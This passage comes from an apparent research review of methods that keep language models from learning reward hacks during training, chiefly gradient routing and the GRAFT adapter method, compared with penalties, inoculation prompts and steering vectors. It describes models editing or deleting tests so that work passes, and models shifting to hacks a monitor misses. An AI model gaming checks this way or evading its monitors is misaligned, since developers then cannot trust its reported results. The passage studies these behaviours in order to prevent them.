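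Continuing the rank-1 run until its proxy reward stops rising would show whether the projection reduces hacking or only delays it. If the proxy reward climbs to about 0.9 while true reward collapses, the projection has only delayed hacking. If both level off with true reward still above 0.5, it has reduced hacking, at least while the projection is in place.

Researchers would also need the control with random directions, trained at its own best learning rate, before crediting the trusted directions with a reduction. A final stage of ordinary reinforcement learning would then show whether the model learns to copy the answers once updates are allowed in all directions again.

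## Confining flagged behaviour to removable parameters

A fixed mask or projection restricts every update in the same way, whether it comes from an honest response or a hack. Gradient routing instead limits updates from suspicious responses to a part of the network that developers later delete. The model can learn to exploit the reward, as long as the exploit ends up in that part.

### Origins in removing knowledge

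Cloud and colleagues developed gradient routing in 2024 mainly to remove knowledge from a model. In one experiment, they trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the stories that mention forests or trees, about a fifth of them. They added neurons to some layers and directed the updates from selected words in the forest stories mostly to those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the general damage.

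Filtering out the forest stories is simpler, and it works well when developers can find them all. But when only some of the forest stories had labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. The unlabelled forest stories had trained the network in the ordinary way, yet much of what the model learned from them also disappeared with the extra neurons. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They propose that the labelled stories create features in the extra neurons that also help the model predict the unlabelled stories. This shrinks the prediction errors, so the rest of the network learns less from those stories. However, gradient routing also worsened performance on ordinary stories.

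Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge escapes the removable parameters. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine its knowledge of Spanish to those parameters, but left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Among models from 8 to 64 million parameters, the share that escaped was smaller in larger models. The unlabelled text was a random sample of the Spanish. Reward hacking is a harder case because a monitor is more likely to miss particular kinds of hacks.

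Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning, with a small agent on a five-by-five grid. The agent was supposed to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the reward distinguished the two only in some episodes. Under ordinary training, the agent avoided ghosts in those episodes and sought out nearby ghosts in the others. Gradient routing trained a separate module for each goal, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. With labels for 5% of the squares, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many. In 2026, Anthropic applied gradient routing to larger pretraining runs, where one run can replace training several models on differently filtered data.

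### Two adapters on a frozen model

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to the reinforcement learning of pretrained language models. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), freezes the original model and adds two sets of neurons to every feed-forward block. Developers keep one set, the retain adapter, and eventually delete the other, the forget adapter. During training, the output of a block is

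$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x),$$

where $g_R$ is the retain adapter and $g_F$ the forget adapter. Both have output weights of zero at the start, so the model initially behaves as before. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two adapters together add about 0.7%. The capacity of a small adapter to hold an exploit, a drawback elsewhere, is useful here.

Each training step has four parts:

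1. With both adapters switched on, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and receives the usual proxy reward.
2. A monitor flags the responses that it identifies as hacks.
3. Unflagged responses update both adapters. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The model also answers "anchor" problems with only the retain adapter switched on, and these answers update only that adapter. Ideally, the anchor problems have no loophole.

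After training, developers delete the forget adapter and deploy the frozen model with the retain adapter. The other parts of the training step always run both adapters together, so without the anchor problems, training would never directly optimize the deployed model.

The doubling in the third part keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. A flagged hack changes one adapter instead of the two that an unflagged hack changes, so without the doubling it would spread more slowly.

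Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the two kinds of behaviour less well. Two LoRA corrections to the same weight matrix add together, as in $W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$. If both had full rank, training on an unflagged response would update both in exactly the same direction, and Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of this effect at low rank. Separate neurons, by contrast, have their own input weights, so they can learn to respond to different things.

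### Changing where a hack is learned, not what it earns

Suppose a model writes four responses to a prompt: a hack the monitor flags, a hack it misses, an honest solution and a failed attempt. The first three earn a proxy reward of 1 and the last earns 0. The table gives each response's GRPO advantage under ordinary training, under a one-point penalty for flagged responses, and under GRAFT.

| Response | Ordinary training | Reward penalty | GRAFT |
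|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hack | +0.58 | −1.00 | +0.77 |
| Unflagged hack | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| Honest solution | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| Failure | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.54 |

The penalty discourages the flagged hack, but it also raises the advantage of the unflagged one from 0.58 to 1.00. Training then favours whichever hacks the monitor misses. GRAFT reinforces both hacks equally, so the model gains nothing by switching between them. (GRAFT's advantages differ slightly from the ordinary ones because it subtracts the average reward of the unflagged responses only. The advantages that train the retain adapter then add up to zero within the group.)

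The last column also shows that the unflagged hack still updates the retain adapter, with the same advantage as the honest solution. GRAFT can work only if something limits how often unflagged hacks occur or how much they change the retain adapter.

### Displacement in Countdown-Code

The main test used Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can edit both its solution and the test. After the model was trained to imitate demonstrations from Khalifa and colleagues, a small share of which contained hacks, it hacked on 4.7% of its attempts. The monitor detected every hack that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of hack.

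With a penalty on flagged responses, the model stopped using the flagged hack. Instead, it deleted the check that each number appears exactly once on about 26% of its attempts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. Its total hack rate was 28%. This is the clearest case of displacement in the research on these methods, and changing the size of the penalty did not alter the pattern. A developer who could see only the proxy reward and the flagged hacks would have preferred this model to those from the other standard methods.

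GRAFT had a very different result. Before the removal, the model used the flagged hack on up to 38% of its attempts. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, hacks of all kinds fell to 1.6%. In a version of the task without a loophole, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before reinforcement learning. (The appendix gives solve rates of 60.2% and 79.2%, which would be a gain of 19 points.)

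The most informative control used the same two adapters without routing, so every response updated both. Ward and colleagues still deleted one adapter at the end. This model solved as many problems as the GRAFT model but hacked on about 22% of its attempts. Adding and deleting an adapter therefore does little by itself. Most of the benefit depends on the monitor's information about which responses should train which weights. Undertraining doesn't explain the difference in hacking, because the two models solved equally many problems. By the definitions used for the four outcomes, this is a reduction, at least over the 200 steps of the experiment. Ward and colleagues did no more reinforcement learning after deleting the adapter, so hacking might return in later training.

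The anchor problems, which came from the programming site LeetCode, made no significant difference here. Without them, GRAFT had a hack rate of 0.4% and a solve rate of 77.8%. Training on the anchor problems alone improved performance on the arithmetic task only slightly.

A penalty causes displacement only if the monitor misses hacks that the model can find. In the same task, Khalifa and colleagues used a penalty that covered every hack, and it worked. Full coverage was possible because every hack requires changing a protected part of the files. Wong and colleagues used better monitors to reduce hacking from 70–100% to zero in two other environments. The workshop paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports that its best methods matched training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose monitors and environments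 in which a penalty fails, and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice.

### Prompts and steering vectors as alternatives

Two other methods let the unwanted behaviour appear during training and then remove its cause. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* with supervised training on programming solutions that worked only for the visible test. When the prompts asked for such solutions, the trained model later wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than a model trained without the instruction. Instructions unrelated to hacking helped much less. In most of their settings, the prompts that worked best also made the model misbehave before training, but small changes in wording could greatly change the results.

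Preventative steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state during training:

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v.$$

Here $h$ is the state at some layer, $\epsilon$ sets the strength, and $v$ is the average state in responses with the unwanted trait minus the average state in responses without it. For reward hacking, Ward and colleagues computed $v$ from responses with and without hacking.

In the Countdown-Code experiment, both methods reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and both models solved fewer problems than the GRAFT model. The comparison slightly favours GRAFT, because Ward and colleagues tuned its learning rate but not the one for inoculation prompting. In a version where only half of the problems had a loophole, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures.

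The two versions may differ because of what the model practises. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for hacks also makes the model produce more of them, which leaves fewer honest solutions to reinforce. Including problems without a loophole would restore some practice at solving problems honestly. Khalifa and colleagues saw a related drawback when they tried inoculation prompting in Countdown-Code. The method nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered.

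Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared the two methods directly, using supervised training on malicious advice. Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91.7 on a 100-point scale of malice. It reached 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompts, at strengths that did similar harm to the learning of a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. The methods differed much more in a model that was already malicious. Compared with further training without protection, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and the prompts by only 0.7. (A single fixed prompt worked better than the rotating set of three used here, but still far less well than steering.)

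Their measurements of the model's internal state suggest why. Ordinary training on malicious text pushes that state further in the malicious direction. An inoculation prompt reduces this push almost to zero, and a steering vector reverses it. The prompt also makes the malicious text easier to predict, so the model has less to learn from it. Steering can make the text harder to predict, so the two methods probably protect the model in different ways.

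Inoculation prompting may also leave the behaviour in place and tie it to a context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious. The models later misbehaved under some harmless system prompts too. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They train it on the unwanted behaviour alone, freeze it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard it. In supervised experiments designed to find harmless prompts that trigger misbehaviour, the simplest version of this method left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting did. Across a larger set of nine experiments, adapters also had the best average trade-offs between wanted and unwanted behaviour, but with wide margins of error. GRAFT's forget adapter is similar, but it learns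 the hacks during the main training run.

### Six small tasks

Ward and colleagues also trained the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2 in six simple environments, including the one with questions about bananas. In each, half of the prompts offered a loophole, and the monitor missed some forms of the hack. Models trained with a penalty or with flagged responses filtered out hacked almost exclusively in the forms that the monitor missed. After the forget adapter was removed, GRAFT models hacked less than those trained with any other method and did better at the intended tasks than the starting model.

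GRAFT still used some penalties in these experiments. Suitable anchor problems were hard to design for such a small model, so Ward and colleagues used the same environment and penalized flagged responses from the retain-only model. These made up a fifth of all responses. Anchoring also mattered more here than in Countdown-Code. Without it, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third.

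In further experiments, the monitor flagged only a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it could recognize. GRAFT models hacked less than penalized models at every level, and even at 10% they often hacked much less than models trained without any intervention. But they often did worse than the penalized models at the intended task.

### Supervised training at 32 billion parameters

In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate stronger models' recorded attempts at programming tasks, which took many steps at a command line. Half of the attempts were hacks, and they labelled a random fifth of those. The labelled hacks updated only the forget adapter, while nearly all the other attempts, including the unlabelled hacks, updated both adapters. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with exploitable grading.

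When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the GRAFT model produced none. The untrained model hacked on about 30% of the tasks, as did a model trained only on honest attempts. A model with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest attempts.

Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and that margin excludes variation between training runs, because each method had only one. It is also debatable whether a model should ignore an explicit request to look for weaknesses in a test. Ward and colleagues present the result only as evidence that routing can change a model's tendencies.

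Without the prompt, the results are unclear because nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks. That includes the method with two adapters and no routing, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. Most of this experiment's evidence for routing therefore comes from tests with the prompt, which is an unusual condition.

Surprisingly, GRAFT did better than perfect filtering when the prompt asked for hacks. Filtering only withholds examples of hacking, so the model keeps whatever tendency to hack it already had. Under GRAFT, the retain adapter may have learned to counteract the forget adapter. On an honest example, the forget adapter's push towards hacking is an error that training can correct through the retain adapter. If that correction remained after the forget adapter was removed, it could lower the model's hack rate below its original level, much as steering did with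 malice. Ward and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Three explanations for the missing hacks

Unflagged hacks earn full reward and update the retain adapter, yet they are nearly absent from the final models. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations.

The model may produce fewer unflagged hacks because it already has a flagged hack that works. In the earlier example of a single hack among 15 failures, the hack had an advantage of about 3.9. If that hack were unflagged and 12 of the failures were flagged hacks instead, its advantage would be about 1.9, because the rewards in the group would vary more. As the flagged hack spreads, the model also tries other approaches less often. This explanation fits the Qwen3-8B experiment, where the model adopted the flagged hack and other kinds never became common. But it can't explain the supervised experiment, where the examples were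 fixed in advance, or the small environments where the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training.

Another possibility is that each unflagged hack causes a smaller update to the retain adapter, an effect Ward and colleagues call inoculation. Training changes a model less when the model already gives the training text a high probability. In the earlier two-token example, if the forget adapter raises the probability $p$ of a token in the hack from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient $1-p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the retain adapter receives a ninth of the signal. This can happen only if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks also makes unflagged ones more likely.

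Some evidence suggests that the forget adapter can learn more than one specific trick. Ward and colleagues tested the Countdown-Code model on LeetCode problems with visible tests. With both adapters on, it hacked on 39.6% of them, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning. Most often, it wrote the expected answer directly into the program, a kind of hack that Countdown-Code does not allow. Without the forget adapter, the rate was 9.9%. But the effect depended on the prompt format and disappeared in four of five variations.

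The third explanation is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update. Consider two neurons, one in each adapter, that can both make a hack more likely. On a response that contains a hack, the forget neuron has an activation of 5 and the retain neuron has an activation of 0.5. Under plain gradient descent, the change in a neuron's output weight is proportional to its activation, so the forget neuron's weight changes ten times as much. A neuron's effect on the model's output is its weight multiplied by its activation, so the forget neuron's effect changes 100 times as much. The forget neuron, which already responded to hacks, therefore accounts for nearly all of the learned change, and removing the forget adapter removes that change.

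Shilov and colleagues found signs of absorption in their bilingual model. Even without labels, Spanish text produced relatively larger gradients in the part of the network reserved for Spanish than in the rest. Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small reward-hacking environments but did not find a strong separation, and they consider their evidence for absorption weak.

In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter that was trained on the labelled hacks and then frozen. A frozen adapter can make other hacks less surprising but cannot absorb anything, so the result suggests that a fixed adapter's inoculation is not the full explanation. The result does not establish absorption, because an adapter that continues to learn may also inoculate better as training goes on. Freezing the forget adapter at different points in a GRAFT run would help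 to separate inoculation from absorption.

### How routing fails

Deleting the forget adapter can remove useful skills as well as hacks. Training on honest responses updates both adapters, so part of what the model learns about the task may end up in the forget adapter. In the four LeetCode and other programming variations where the full model hacked no more than usual, removing the forget adapter still lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

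Routing can also leave the model without honest solutions to learn from. In one of the small environments, the model must sort a list of numbers but can earn reward by copying the list unchanged. Ward and colleagues made a version in which the prompts barely indicated where copying would earn reward. The model began to copy every list, so training had no sorted lists to reinforce in either adapter. GRAFT could not correct this because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty did slightly better because it reduced the reward for copying, which created an incentive to learn sorting on more of the prompts.

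The most serious failure for safety occurs when flagged and unflagged hacks have too little in common. In a small addition environment, Ward and colleagues swapped the hacks that the monitor flagged with those it missed. After training, the model hacked about 60% of the time, even without the forget adapter. The same swap made little difference in two question-answering environments.

In the addition environment, the exchanged monitor would have missed about four-fifths of the hacks in the starting model's responses. Yet GRAFT often worked when a monitor flagged only a random tenth of the hacks it could recognize. The variety of flagged hacks may matter more than their number, because a random tenth still includes examples of every recognizable form, while a monitor that misses a whole category gives the forget adapter no examples of it. The monitors in these reinforcement learning experiments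 followed simple rules, so it is unknown how GRAFT would work with an AI judge, whose mistakes are harder to describe in advance.

Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors combine penalties and routing, using some monitors to change the reward and others to route updates. A penalty is less risky when its monitor rarely misses a hack, while routing is better suited to a monitor that the model might learn to evade.
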